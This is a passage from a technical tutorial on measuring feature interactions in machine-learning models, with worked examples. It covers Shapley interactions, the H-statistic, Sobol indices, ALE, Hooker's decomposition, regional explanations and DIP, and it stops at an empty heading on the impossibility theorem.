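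*What Are Shapley Interactions, and Why Should You Care?*, the introduction to the shapiq library, uses the example of a house near San Francisco with a predicted price of $454,000. The house's Shapley values credit both longitude and latitude. At order two, latitude's own contribution falls to about zero and a joint contribution with longitude appears, so the introduction concludes that latitude matters only in combination with longitude. That may well be right for house prices, but a main effect near zero doesn't establish it. The order-two entry for latitude also contains negative shares of every larger interaction that includes latitude, and these can cancel a real main effect. Recomputing the scores at order three would show how much the near-zero value depends on the choice of maximum order.

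## The mathematics of global interaction measures

A local score covers one prediction. Measuring how much a model relies on an interaction in general requires summarising its behaviour over many cases, so the result depends on the population as well as the model. A simple example is $f = x_1x_2$, where the two features are independent and each has mean $m$ and variance 1.

### Partial dependence and individual curves

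The partial dependence of a model on a set of features $S$ is its average output when those features take given values:

$$F_S(x_S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{-S})]$$

This is the value function for marginal replacement, computed over a range of values instead of at one person's values. It combines each value with every person's other features, and so treats the features in $S$ as independent of the rest. For the product model, averaging over $x_2$ gives the straight line $F_1(x_1) = mx_1$.

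Individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, from *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013), plot the model's predictions separately for each case. Each curve shows how the prediction changes as one feature varies and the case's other features stay fixed. The partial dependence curve is the average of these curves at each point.

If feature $j$ interacts with no other feature, the model is a function of $x_j$ plus a function of the other features. Two people's curves then differ only by a constant, so they are parallel. Curves that are not parallel therefore reveal an interaction. In the product model, a person with $x_2 = 3$ has a line with slope 3, and a person with $x_2 = -1$ has one with slope −1. Differences in height can make such patterns hard to see, so *Peeking Inside the Black Box* also offers centred curves, which remove these differences, and derivative curves, which show each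 curve's slope. In the product model, these slopes have mean $m$ and standard deviation 1.

A partial dependence curve shows only the mean of the individual slopes. If a feature's effect is +1 per unit in half the population and −1 in the other half, the partial dependence curve is flat, while the ICE plot shows two crossing lines.

ICE curves do not show which other feature causes the crossing. Analysts often colour the curves by a second feature to find out, but Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023) point out in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* that clear patterns become harder to find when the interactions are complex. A two-feature partial dependence surface would show the interaction directly, but the analyst has to know which pair to plot, and 20 features form 190 pairs.

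### The H-statistic

In *Predictive Learning via Rule Ensembles*, Friedman and Popescu (2008) proposed a number for ranking pairs. Centre every partial dependence function so that its mean over the data is zero. If features $j$ and $k$ do not interact, their joint function equals the sum of their separate ones. The H-statistic measures how far this equality fails:

$$H^2_{jk} = \frac{\sum_i \bigl[F_{jk}(x_{ij},x_{ik}) - F_j(x_{ij}) - F_k(x_{ik})\bigr]^2}{\sum_i F_{jk}(x_{ij},x_{ik})^2}$$

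The sums run over the cases in the data. The numerator adds the squared differences between the joint effect and the sum of the two separate effects, and the denominator is the total variation of the joint effect. The ratio is zero if the model has no interaction between the two features.

For the product model, the centred joint function is $x_1x_2 - m^2$ and the separate ones are $m(x_1 - m)$ and $m(x_2 - m)$. Subtracting them leaves

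$$x_1x_2 - mx_1 - mx_2 + m^2 = (x_1-m)(x_2-m)$$

This interaction has variance 1. The main effects have variance $m^2$ each, so the joint effect has variance $1 + 2m^2$, and

$$H^2 = \frac{1}{1+2m^2}$$

| Mean of both features | Variance from main effects | Variance from the interaction | H² | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 18 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

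The model is $x_1x_2$ in every row. When the mean is 0, the slope of $x_1$ is negative as often as it is positive, so the average effect is zero and the interaction accounts for all the variation. When the mean is 3, the slope is nearly always positive, and a main effect with slope 3 captures most of the variation. Two hospitals that run the same model on different patients could therefore correctly report very different interaction strengths.

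The last column gives the square root, H, because Friedman and Popescu plot H in their examples. A reader who mistakes an H of 0.23 for a squared value would overstate the interaction's share of the variance more than fourfold.

A low value also does not rule out a large interaction effect for unusual people. In the population with mean 3, someone two standard deviations below the mean on both features has $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ and a prediction of 1. The constant and main effects alone would give −3, so the interaction contributes 4 points for this person, even though it makes up only 5 per cent of the variance in the population.

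The denominator causes a different problem, because it contains only the joint effect of the pair, however small that is. In $0.1x_1x_2 + 10x_3$, with independent features of mean 0 and variance 1, the pair $(x_1, x_2)$ has the maximum H² of 1 but accounts for about 0.01 per cent of the model's variance. Rankings suffer too. *REPID* (2022) proves that the statistic depends on the main effects of the two features, so the pair with the highest value need not have the strongest interaction. Take the model

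$$3x_1 + 3x_2 + 2x_1x_2 + 0.5x_3x_4$$

with the same kind of features. The pair $(x_1, x_2)$ has an interaction variance of 4 and an H² of 0.18. The pair $(x_3, x_4)$ has an interaction variance of only 0.25 but an H² of 1. Friedman and Popescu suggest dividing by the variance of the whole model when the aim is to find influential interactions, which gives 0.18 and 0.01 and restores the order. With the original denominator, two nearly irrelevant features can rank first because of estimation noise, and in a simulation in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) the top pairs were indeed ones that the true formula did not contain.

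Friedman and Popescu define two further versions of their statistic. One tests whether feature $j$ interacts with any other feature by comparing the whole model with the sum of the partial dependence on $j$ and the partial dependence on all other features together. The other tests for a three-way interaction by removing the effects of single features and pairs. They recommend starting with the first test and looking for the specific features that $j$ interacts with only if that test detects an interaction.

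*Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024) notes that H² can exceed 1 when features are dependent. This cannot happen with independent features, because the interaction and the main effects are then uncorrelated and their variances add up. Suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two factors is present, and that 19 per cent of people have both factors, 79 per cent have neither, and 1 per cent have each factor alone. The output is 0 for 98 per cent of people, so its variance is only 0.02. Partial dependence combines the factors as if they were independent, so adding either factor seems to raise the average output from 0.2 to 0.8. The gaps between the model's output and the sum of these apparent main effects have a variance of 0.23, which makes H² about 11.7.

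There is also no agreed value above which an interaction counts as strong, and estimation error alone usually makes H positive. Friedman and Popescu therefore compare H with the values it takes by chance when there is no interaction. They fit an additive model to the data, shuffle its residuals and add them back to its predictions, which produces artificial outcomes without any interaction. Then they retrain the full model on these outcomes and compute H again, repeating the procedure many times. This requires refitting the model each time, which may be impossible for someone who has access only to its predictions.

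The statistic takes a lot of computation even without the benchmark. According to the textbook chapter *Feature Interaction*, a pair of features can require up to $2n^2$ predictions for $n$ cases, or 2 million for 1,000 cases. Using a random sample of the cases reduces the computation but makes the statistic less stable.

### Sobol indices

Sensitivity analysis, the study of how uncertainty in a model's inputs affects its output, has a related measure, which the mathematician Ilya Sobol introduced in 1993. It starts from the functional ANOVA under marginal replacement. If the features are independent, the main effects and interactions are all uncorrelated, so their variances sum to the variance of the model. The Sobol index of a set $S$ is its share:

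$$S_S = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(f_S(X_S))}{\mathrm{Var}(f(X))}$$

For the product model with mean 1, the two main effects and the interaction each have a Sobol index of 1/3. In a model with only two features, the interaction index equals H², because the joint effect of the pair is the whole model. In larger models, the Sobol index corresponds to the version of H² that divides by the variance of the whole model.

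A feature's total Sobol index adds up the variance shares of every term that contains it. Both features of the product model have a total index of 2/3, and these sum to 4/3 because each includes the interaction. Total indices therefore measure how much of the variance involves each feature but do not divide the variance between features.

This variance decomposition requires independent features. When features are correlated, the components generally are too, so the model's variance also includes covariances between components. These covariances can be negative and do not belong to any single component, so the shares may not sum to 1.

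### Permutation importance

Permutation importance is a common way to rank features by how much they contribute to a model's accuracy. It shuffles one feature's values across the cases and records how much the prediction error rises. Shuffling breaks every relationship that involves the feature, including its interactions. The score therefore combines the feature's own importance with that of all its interactions, as Molnar and colleagues warn.

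The product model shows how the double counting arises. Suppose the outcome is $x_1x_2$ plus random noise, and the measure of error is the mean squared error. Replacing $x_1$ with an independent draw $x_1'$ raises the error by

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(x_1x_2 - x_1'x_2)^2\bigr] = 2(1+m^2)$$

The main effect contributes $2m^2$ of this score and the interaction contributes 2. The score for $x_2$ is the same and includes the same interaction. With a mean of 1, each feature has a score of 4, but shuffling both at once raises the error by 6 rather than 8, because the joint score counts the interaction once. With a mean of 0, the score is 2 for each feature and for the pair, so each feature appears to carry all of the model's predictive power. An interaction among five features would be counted in all five of their scores.

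The scores are therefore not shares of a total. In this example, comparing the sum of the separate scores with the score for the group shows the overlap. Molnar and colleagues also point to a method by Casalicchio and others that divides the importance of each interaction among its features, much as the Shapley value divides a prediction among features.

The calculation above assumed independent features. When features are strongly correlated, scores that shuffle a feature freely often differ drastically from scores that preserve its relationship to the other features, as *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) notes.

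### Accumulated local effects

Partial dependence sets a feature to values that may be implausible for the person concerned. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed accumulated local effects (ALE) to avoid most of this extrapolation. The method divides the range of a feature into short intervals. For each case in an interval, it computes how much the prediction changes when the feature moves from the lower end of that interval to the upper end. It averages these changes within each interval and adds the averages up from left to right. In the limit of very short intervals, the curve is

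$$\mathrm{ALE}_j(x) = \int_{z_0}^{x} \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\,\Big|\, X_j = z\right] dz - \text{constant}$$

where the constant gives the curve a mean of zero. The expectation uses conditional replacement, so the features need not be independent, but there must be enough cases in every interval.

ALE separates the effects of correlated features by taking the difference in predictions within each case before averaging. In the model $x_1 + x_2^2$, moving $x_1$ across an interval changes the prediction by the interval's width, whatever the value of $x_2$, so ALE recovers the straight line for $x_1$. Averaging the predictions for cases with similar values of $x_1$ would mix in the effect of $x_2$ whenever the two features were correlated.

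For a pair of features, ALE uses a grid of rectangular cells. For each case, it takes the discrete derivative used in the local scores, a difference of differences, across the four corners of the case's cell. It averages these differences within each cell, accumulates the averages across the grid, and subtracts the main effects of the resulting surface, so that the second-order plot contains only interaction. In the product model, the difference for a cell is its width times its height. With independent features, the final surface is $(x_1-m)(x_2-m)$, the same as under partial dependence.

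The plot leaves out main effects, so its slope is not the effect of the feature. Apley illustrates this with a boosted-tree model that predicts from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. For 75-year-olds, the interaction surface for age and working hours falls by 0.5 on the log-odds scale between 35 and 80 hours a week. With the main effect of hours added, the log-odds rise by about 0.6. The predicted odds of earning more than $50,000 increase with hours at every age, but the interaction makes the increase smaller for the oldest people.

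ALE also requires much less computation than partial dependence. For a pair of features, ALE takes four predictions per case regardless of grid size, while partial dependence takes one per case for every grid point. With 50 values per feature, partial dependence therefore needs 625 times as many predictions. In the census example, the second-order ALE plot took about 15 seconds, and the partial dependence version took about 35 minutes on a coarser grid. The two plots looked nearly identical, so the choice between them mattered little in that case except for computing time. However, ALE has no data for estimating effects in grid cells that contain no cases, and strongly correlated features leave many cells empty.

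The methods do disagree about the product model once its features are correlated. Let both have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, and let them be normally distributed. Partial dependence still gives main effects of zero and an interaction of $x_1x_2$. Under ALE, the slope of $x_1$ is $x_2$, which averages $\rho z$ among people with $x_1 = z$. Accumulating it gives a main effect of $\rho(x_1^2-1)/2$ and leaves an interaction of $x_1x_2 - \rho(x_1^2+x_2^2)/2$. (Apley's text prints the main effect without the factor of one half, which does not follow from his definition.)

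A curved main effect can be informative even in a model that contains only a product, although Molnar and colleagues mention that ALE can produce unintuitive plots for simple linear models with interactions. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ have a strong positive correlation, people with a high $x_1$ tend to have a high $x_2$, so raising $x_1$ tends to raise their prediction, while for people with a low $x_1$ it tends to lower it. Apley calls the debate over which main effect is better largely academic, because nobody should interpret main effects alone when there is a strong interaction. That is sound advice for someone who looks at plots of both the main effects and the interaction, but the choice of method matters in the many reports that show only the main effects.

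### Hooker's decomposition and purification

In 2007, Giles Hooker proposed a functional ANOVA for dependent features. It requires each interaction to be uncorrelated, under the actual joint distribution, with every function of a smaller subset of the same features. For a pair of features, this means the interaction must average zero among people who share a value of either feature. Anything a main effect could explain therefore goes into the main effects. Two main effects may still be correlated with each other, so the sum $x_1 + x_2$ keeps its two terms even if the features are correlated.

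For the correlated product, this rule gives $x_1$ a main effect of $\frac{\rho}{1+\rho^2}(x_1^2-1)$, and the main effect of $x_2$ has the same form. With a correlation of 0.5, the prediction of 4 at the point (2, 2) splits in three ways, depending on the method.

| | Constant | Each main effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Accumulated local effects | 0.5 | 0.75 | 2 |
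| Hooker's decomposition | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

Each row adds up to 4. The interaction surfaces differ only by functions of single features, so all the methods give the same difference of differences between any four corners, which is the part that no additive model can reproduce. The methods differ in how much of the rest they count as interaction.

The same ambiguity affects models that contain explicit interaction terms, such as additive models with one table for each selected pair. An analyst can move part of a main effect into a pairwise table without changing any prediction, so the fitted table has no fixed meaning. Benjamin Lengerich and colleagues apply Hooker's rule to such tables and call the procedure purification. It subtracts each row's average, weighted by how common each cell is, from each cell in the row and adds it to the main effect of the row's feature. It does the same for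 the columns, and repeats both steps until all the averages are zero.

In the two-factor risk model, 40 per cent of the population has both factors, 40 per cent has neither and 10 per cent has each one alone. Purifying the term 5ab under this distribution leaves an interaction of 0.5 for people who have both factors or neither and −2 for people who have only one. Each factor's main effect rises to 2.25 for people who have it. For a person with both factors, the prediction of 9 is the sum of a constant of 4, two main effects of 2.25 and an interaction of 0.5. The earlier value functions gave interactions of 5, 2 and −2.2 for the same person. If the two factors were independent, a single pass of purification would be enough.

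Purification makes the split unique for a given population, which allows a fair comparison between two models on the same data, but the split still depends on the population. The weights for a two-feature table require only the frequency of each cell, while those for a full decomposition of a black-box model require an estimate of the joint distribution of all the features. Apley objects that this distribution is difficult to estimate with many features, and that all the components have to be solved for at once.

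### Regional explanations

Even after carefully purifying the interaction, a method still represents a feature's main effect with one curve for the whole population. Regional explanations divide the population into groups in which the feature has nearly the same effect on everyone, and draw a separate curve for each group.

Herbinger and colleagues' method, GADGET, first centres each ICE curve at its own mean, which leaves only effects involving the plotted feature. In the model $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_1x_2$, for instance, centring the curves for $x_1$ removes $x_3$. The spread of the centred curves around their average comes only from interactions. GADGET tries every threshold on every candidate feature and chooses the split that most reduces this spread, summed over the features of interest. It then splits the resulting groups in the same way, and the user decides when to stop. ALE or SHAP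 values can replace the ICE curves, which is useful when features are correlated.

One test of GADGET used a simulated outcome of $3x_1$ when $x_3$ is positive and $-3x_1$ otherwise, plus $x_3$ and noise. A small neural network trained on 500 cases explained 94 per cent of the variance in new data. The overall partial dependence curve for $x_1$ was nearly flat. GADGET made one split, at $x_3 \approx 0$, which removed almost all of the spread and showed the two opposite effects.

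That is the easiest kind of case because the interaction switches at a single threshold. Herbinger and colleagues prove that the spread eventually reaches zero if the candidate features include all those that interact with the features of interest, but the number of groups can become large. In the product model, the effect of $x_1$ changes gradually with $x_2$. If $x_2$ is uniformly distributed, splitting its range in half leaves a quarter of the variance in the slopes, and splitting it into four equal parts leaves a sixteenth, but no finite number of splits removes all the variance. The analyst has to balance the accuracy of the curves against the number a reader can take in.

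The groups also depend on which features share them. GADGET uses one set of groups for all the features of interest, while REPID, an earlier method, finds separate groups for each feature. Shared groups are easier to describe, but they can split the curves of a feature that has no interactions. Separate groups can record the same interaction twice, because an interaction between two features spreads out the curves of both.

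*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) turns regional curves into a standalone model, called a CALM. The method trains an accurate reference model, finds separate groups for each feature, and keeps a feature's groups only if they improve an additive approximation of the reference model by at least 1 percentage point of explained variance. This removes most of the duplicates. The method then fits the curves to the original data. For bicycle rentals, the resulting model has two curves for the hour of the day, one for working days, with peaks at the morning and evening commute, and one for days off, with a single broad peak around midday. On that dataset, the CALM closed 83 per cent of the gap in prediction error between a purely additive model and one with pairwise terms.

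A CALM makes the predictions itself, so its curves cannot misdescribe the predicting model, as a post-hoc explanation can. But it derives its groups only from the reference model's behaviour, so its curves will miss any interaction that the reference model did not learn.

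## When exactly computed scores mislead

Enough computation removes the sampling noise from an interaction score, but the score can still mislead because it depends on how the features correlate, what the model does where it has no data, and which output the analyst chose to explain. Its sign can also have more than one meaning. Examples small enough to work by hand show each of these problems.

### Interactions in a model that only adds

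Conditional replacement can produce a nonzero interaction for an additive model, as it did earlier with $x_1 + x_2$. Suppose both features are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and a person has a value of 1 on each. Knowing that $x_1$ is 1 raises the expected value of $x_2$ from 0 to 0.8, so the expected output rises from 0 to 1.8. The same holds for $x_2$, so each main effect is 1.8. Since the prediction is 2, the interaction is 2 − 1.8 − 1.8 = −1.6.

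Fumagalli and colleagues give formulas for linear models in general. For $\beta_1x_1 + \beta_2x_2$ with features like these and a correlation of $\rho$, the conditional interaction is

$$-\rho\,(\beta_2x_1 + \beta_1x_2)$$

The size of the interaction depends on the correlation, the two separate coefficients and the person's own values. If the correlation were −0.8, the same person would have main effects of 0.2 and an interaction of +1.6. Someone with the values 1 and −1 has an interaction of 0 in either population.

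A feature that the model ignores can have a nonzero conditional Shapley value and a nonzero interaction with another feature. If the model is $x_1$ and the correlation is still 0.8, then for the person whose features both equal 1, $x_2$ has a main effect of 0.8 and the pair has an interaction of −0.8. The Shapley values are 0.6 for $x_1$ and 0.4 for $x_2$.

These interactions correctly adjust for double counting, as does the negative interaction in the two-factor risk model. But −1.6 does not mean that one feature weakens the other's effect inside the model.

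Marginal replacement gives $x_1 + x_2$ no interaction at any correlation, but when the model contains an interaction, the scores can change with the correlation. For the model $x_1x_2$ and the same person, independent features would give a constant of 0, main effects of 0 and an interaction of 1. With a correlation of 0.8, the constant is 0.8, each main effect is −0.8 and the interaction is 1.8. The constant is the average product over real people, whose two values tend to go together. When the method fixes one value and draws the other independently, the average drops from 0.8 to 0, and this drop is the main effect of −0.8.

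### Two models that the data cannot tell apart

Now let $x_1$ always equal $x_2$, as it would if two columns recorded the same measurement. The models $x_1^2$ and $x_1x_2$ then make the same prediction for every case, in the training data and in any test data from the same source, so no sample, however large, favours one over the other. For a person with $x_1 = x_2 = 2$, both models predict 4, and the scores are as follows.

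| Model and replacement rule | Constant | Main effect of $x_1$ | Main effect of $x_2$ | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1^2$, marginal | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1x_2$, marginal | 1 | −1 | −1 | 5 |
| Either model, conditional | 1 | 3 | 3 | −3 |

The constant is 1 throughout because the square of a standard normal variable has a mean of 1. Under marginal replacement, fixing $x_1$ at 2 makes the first model output 4 whatever $x_2$ is, while the second model outputs $2x_2$, which averages 0. Under conditional replacement, each feature determines the other, so knowing either one makes the expected output 4.

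The marginal interaction could be any number. Adding $c(x_1 - x_2)^2$ to either model changes no prediction on the data, because the term is zero whenever the features are equal. When expanded, the term contains $-2c\,x_1x_2$, so it changes the marginal interaction for this person by $-10c$. With $c = -10$, adding the term to $x_1^2$ gives a model that fits the data exactly as well but has an interaction of 100.

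These differences come from extrapolation, which means evaluating a model on combinations of features that are rare or absent in its training data. To compute a marginal score, the method combines this person's $x_1$ of 2 with other people's values of $x_2$, such as −1, a combination that nobody in the data has. The first model outputs 4 there and the second outputs −2, and no observation indicates which is right. Which model was learned depended on the training algorithm's built-in biases, for example toward smooth functions or toward splits on one feature at a time.

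A strong correlation comes close to the extreme case of exact equality. With a correlation of 0.99, the two models' predictions have a mean squared difference of about 0.02, while the outcome has a variance of about 2. Choosing between the models therefore requires detecting a difference of 1 per cent in explained variance. Their marginal interactions for this person are still 0 and 4.99, but their conditional interactions are −2.94 and −2.93.

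### True to the model or true to the data

This example underlies a long dispute over whether an explanation should be true to the model or true to the data. Marginal replacement gives the two formulas different scores, while conditional replacement gives them the same scores because they make the same predictions wherever data exist.

The case for being true to the model is that $x_1^2$ and $x_1x_2$ are different functions. If a sensor fails and the system receives $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = -2$, the first outputs 4 and the second outputs −4. An engineer who wants to predict the system's behavior needs an explanation that distinguishes the two, which the conditional one does not. Conditional scores also give credit to features that the model ignores, as with the model $x_1$.

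Other researchers want to use the model to learn about the world. König and colleagues avoid marginal replacement because, in their view, it gives no insight into the data-generating process. *INSTASHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) argues that baseline and marginal methods put too much weight on the algebra of the model and too little on the statistical structure of the data. In the example, a scientist who reported an interaction of 5 would be describing the formula the algorithm happened to pick from many equally good ones.

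Each side is right about its own question, but a scientist would probably want to know whether the two features interact in the world, and neither score shows that. The 0 and the 5 depend on the fitted formula, and the −3 depends on the correlation. Only cases in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ could show whether the features interact, and those have to come from an experiment or another population.

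Computing both versions is a useful check. The two agree when the features are independent, so a large gap shows that dependence among the features affects the score, but not which version to use.

### A change of output scale

Correlation plays no part in the next problem. Suppose a classifier starts from log-odds of −4 and each of two factors adds 2. On the log-odds scale, the model is a plain sum and the interaction is zero. In probabilities, the output is 0.018 with neither factor, 0.119 with one and 0.5 with both. The interaction is

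$$0.5 - 0.119 - 0.119 + 0.018 = 0.28$$

That is more than half of the predicted probability. The curve that turns log-odds into probabilities is flat at both ends and steep in the middle, so the second factor moves the probability further than the first did. The same two factors interact differently for people who start elsewhere on the curve.

| Log-odds with neither factor | Probability with neither | With one | With both | Interaction in probability |
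|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.119 | 0.5 | +0.28 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.5 | 0.881 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.982 | −0.28 |

In the model, each factor has the same effect on everyone, but an analyst who plotted these scores might conclude that the factors reinforce each other in low-risk people and weaken each other in high-risk people.

The interaction also changes when the output is a decision instead of a probability. With a threshold of 0.3, the system flags a person in the first row only if both factors are present, so the outputs are 0, 0, 0 and 1 and the interaction is +1. With a threshold of 0.1, either factor is enough, so the outputs are 0, 1, 1 and 1 and the interaction is −1. The same additive model therefore gives interactions of 0, 0.28, 1 and −1 for one person, depending on the scale and threshold.

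Published methods use different scales. For problems with several classes, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* explains the score that the model computes before converting it to a probability. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, explains the probability of whichever class the model predicts for the case. In a two-class problem, the probability of one class is 1 minus the probability of the other, so every interaction changes sign when the explained class changes. Under Oh's convention, two similar people on either side of the decision boundary can therefore have opposite scores only because the model predicts different classes for them.

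Some interactions remain under any increasing change of scale. If factor A raises the output when B is absent and lowers it when B is present, it does so in both log-odds and probabilities, because an increasing transformation preserves order. If A always changes the output in the same direction but by different amounts, the interaction may disappear on another scale. A claim about how a model combines two features is therefore better supported when A's effect reverses direction. When only the size of the effect changes, the probability scale suits questions about expected numbers of cases, and the log-odds scale suits questions about the structure of a model that adds log-odds internally.

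### The same score for opposite mechanisms

The thresholds above turned one model into an AND rule and an OR rule, which had interactions of opposite sign. Oh constructed an example in which the two kinds of rule have the same interaction. It has two independent features, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and a value is high if it exceeds 0.5. The OR rule outputs 1 if at least one feature is high, and the AND rule outputs 1 only if both are. Oh evaluated the OR rule when both features are high, and the AND rule when only $x_1$ is.

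| | OR rule, both high | AND rule, only $x_1$ high |
|---|---|---|
| Output for this case | 1 | 0 |
| Average output with nothing known | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Output with only $x_1$ known | 1 | 0.5 |
| Output with only $x_2$ known | 1 | 0 |
| Main effect of $x_1$ | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Main effect of $x_2$ | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Interaction | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Shapley value of $x_1$ | 0.125 | 0.125 |

In the OR case, the features substitute for each other, since either one guarantees an output of 1. In the AND case, $x_1$ would have raised the average output to 0.5, but the low value of $x_2$ makes the output 0. Someone who wants to change the output has to lower both features in the OR case, but raise $x_2$ in the AND case. Yet $x_1$ has the same main effect, interaction and Shapley value in both.

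The two interactions are exactly equal only when half of the values are high. If a share $p$ of the values is high, the interaction is $-(1-p)^2$ for the OR case and $-p(1-p)$ for the AND case. With $p = 0.2$, these are −0.64 and −0.16. But both are negative for every $p$ between 0 and 1, so the sign can't be used to distinguish substitution from switching off.

The two cases differ in the effect of $x_2$ by itself, which is +0.25 in one and −0.25 in the other. Oh builds a labelling method on this difference. For each feature, it measures three things against a sample of background cases: the effect of the feature alone, its effect in context (when the other features already have the person's values), and the effect of those other features without it. In both of Oh's cases, $x_1$ has an effect of 0.25 alone and 0 in context. When a feature's effect is weaker in context, the method calls the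 feature redundant if the others push in the same direction and make up at least half of the lost effect, and gated if they do not. Four other labels cover features that are inactive, act the same way alone and in context, gain strength from the context, or reverse direction. The labels depend on the smallest effect that counts as relevant, a threshold the user has to set.

Oh points out that the same taxonomy works on Shapley-based scores if one also looks at the attributions of the remaining features. Readers can therefore often recover the mechanism from a full SHAP matrix, but not from a ranked list of interactions.

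The sign of an interaction score also depends on the reference population. If the features are independent and have population means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, a term $c\,x_1x_2$ has a marginal interaction of $c(x_1-\mu_1)(x_2-\mu_2)$, as in the earlier product model. Suppose $c$ is −5 and both means are 0.5, so that each feature reduces the effect of the other. A person with the values 0.9 and 0.9 has an interaction of −0.8, as expected, but a person with 0.9 and 0.1 has +0.8. The positive score does not mean that the two features strengthen each other's effects, only that the second reduces the effect of the first by less than it does for an average person.

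### Separating interaction from dependence

Oh's labels concern how features act in the model. König and colleagues developed DIP ("disentangling interactions and dependencies") to separate interaction from correlation in the data. It applies to predictive power over a whole population, not to single predictions. The predictive power $v(S)$ of a set of features $S$ is the variance of the outcome that the best possible predictor can explain using only those features. For a group of features $J$ and the remaining features $\bar J$, DIP explains why their joint power differs from the sum of their separate powers.

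It does so by comparing the best predictor $f$ with the best predictor of the form $g = g_J + g_{\bar J}$, which allows any interactions inside a group but none between groups. The remainder $h = f - g$ is the interaction. This is the same rule as in Hooker's decomposition when there are two features: whatever an additive model can explain counts as a main effect. König and colleagues prove that

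$$v(J \cup \bar J) - v(J) - v(\bar J) = \mathrm{Var}(h) - \mathrm{Dep}$$

$$\mathrm{Dep} = \mathrm{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[g_J \mid X_{\bar J}]\bigr) + \mathrm{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[g_{\bar J} \mid X_J]\bigr) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(g_J, g_{\bar J})$$

The first term, the interaction surplus, depends only on $h$. The dependence term depends only on the main effects, and it is zero when the groups are independent. Its first two parts measure how well each group predicts the other group's main effect. The covariance can have either sign.

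For the sum $x_1 + x_2$ with a correlation of 0.8, each feature alone explains a variance of 3.24. Together they explain 3.6, which is 2.88 less than their individual values added together. An additive model fits perfectly, so the interaction surplus is 0 and DIP assigns the whole 2.88 to dependence. Of this, 1.28 comes from cross-prediction and 1.6 from the covariance term.

König and colleagues give three more examples about exam points. Each feature is a yes-or-no variable that is 1 for half of the students. The features have the same value for three quarters of students in the first and third examples, and for one quarter in the second.

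| Points | Power of $X_1$ | Power of $X_2$ | Power of both | Joint minus separate | Interaction surplus | Contribution of dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4X_1 + 4X_2$ | 9 | 9 | 12 | −6 | 0 | −6 |
| $4X_1 + 2X_2$ | 2.25 | 0 | 3 | +0.75 | 0 | +0.75 |
| $8(X_1 \text{ or } X_2) - 1$ | 9 | 9 | 15 | −3 | 3 | −6 |

In the middle row, $X_1$ stands for doing the homework and $X_2$ for attending a review session, which adds 2 points. Students who skip their homework are more likely to attend, and the points they lose by skipping it exactly offset the points they gain from the session. Attendance therefore helps prediction only when one also knows who did the homework, so the two features predict more together than separately, even though they do not interact. In the last row, the overlap between the features hides an interaction. DIP also distinguishes the two worlds from the start of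 the report, in which interaction and correlation cancelled out. In the world with the interaction, the surplus is 26 per cent of the outcome variance, and dependence subtracts the same amount.

König and colleagues also applied DIP to a real dataset, predicting the quality of 6,496 wines from ten chemical measurements. They scored each feature by how much predictive power was lost without it. Residual sugar scored high and citric acidity scored close to zero. DIP showed that sugar's high score came from cooperation with other features. Sugar raises density, and the two have opposite effects on quality, which cancel out unless the model uses both. Citric acidity was one of the best predictors by itself, but other features, mainly volatile acidity, carried the same information.

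For each split into two groups, DIP requires only three additional model fits. Its result depends on the quality of the fitted models, and a weak full model will understate the surplus. When $x_1$ always equals $x_2$, the surplus is zero for both $x_1^2$ and $x_1x_2$, because an additive model matches either one on the data. A zero surplus therefore means that prediction does not require an interaction, but one may still exist. The surplus also has no sign, so it is 1/16 for both the OR rule and the AND rule when the features are independent and each is high half of the time.

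Enouen and Liu's InstaSHAP instead trains an additive model with functions for single features and selected groups. Each training step hides a random set of features, switches off every function that uses one of them, and fits the remaining functions to the expected output given the visible features. After training, computing a feature's Shapley value only requires summing the functions that use it, each divided by its number of features.

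They then sort interactions into synergy and redundancy. An interaction exists if its component in the conditional functional ANOVA has a positive variance. It is synergy if the component's covariance with the model's output is positive, and redundancy if the covariance is negative. This correctly labels $x_1 + x_2$ with a correlation of 0.8 as redundancy. But with two features, the covariance equals the joint power minus the two separate powers, and DIP had to split up this quantity because it mixes interaction with dependence. If the correlation is −0.8, the same sum has a covariance of +0.32 and is labeled synergy. The exam rule with "or" counts as redundancy despite its interaction surplus. Enouen and Liu acknowledge that these covariances conflate synergistic and redundant effects, so the labels describe only the net result.

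Their real examples have the same weakness. On forest cover data, an additive model was 72.4 per cent accurate, a neural network 80.4 and an additive model with low-order interactions 82.2. Enouen and Liu present this as a case of redundancy, since altitude and soil type are correlated. But redundancy alone would not lower an additive model's accuracy, because two features that carry the same information need no joint term. The gap of almost ten points between the two additive models suggests that some features interact in the sense of DIP.

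Enouen and Liu also propose a practical test, which is to train an additive model on the same data and trust SHAP values in general only if that model matches the black box. A mismatch shows that single-feature scores leave out something the black box uses, but a match is weaker evidence that the scores can be trusted. An additive model matches the model $x_1$ perfectly, yet the conditional Shapley value of the unused $x_2$ was 0.4. Where $x_1$ always equals $x_2$, an additive model also matches $x_1x_2$ perfectly, yet the marginal interaction was 5.

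### What the impossibility theorem implies

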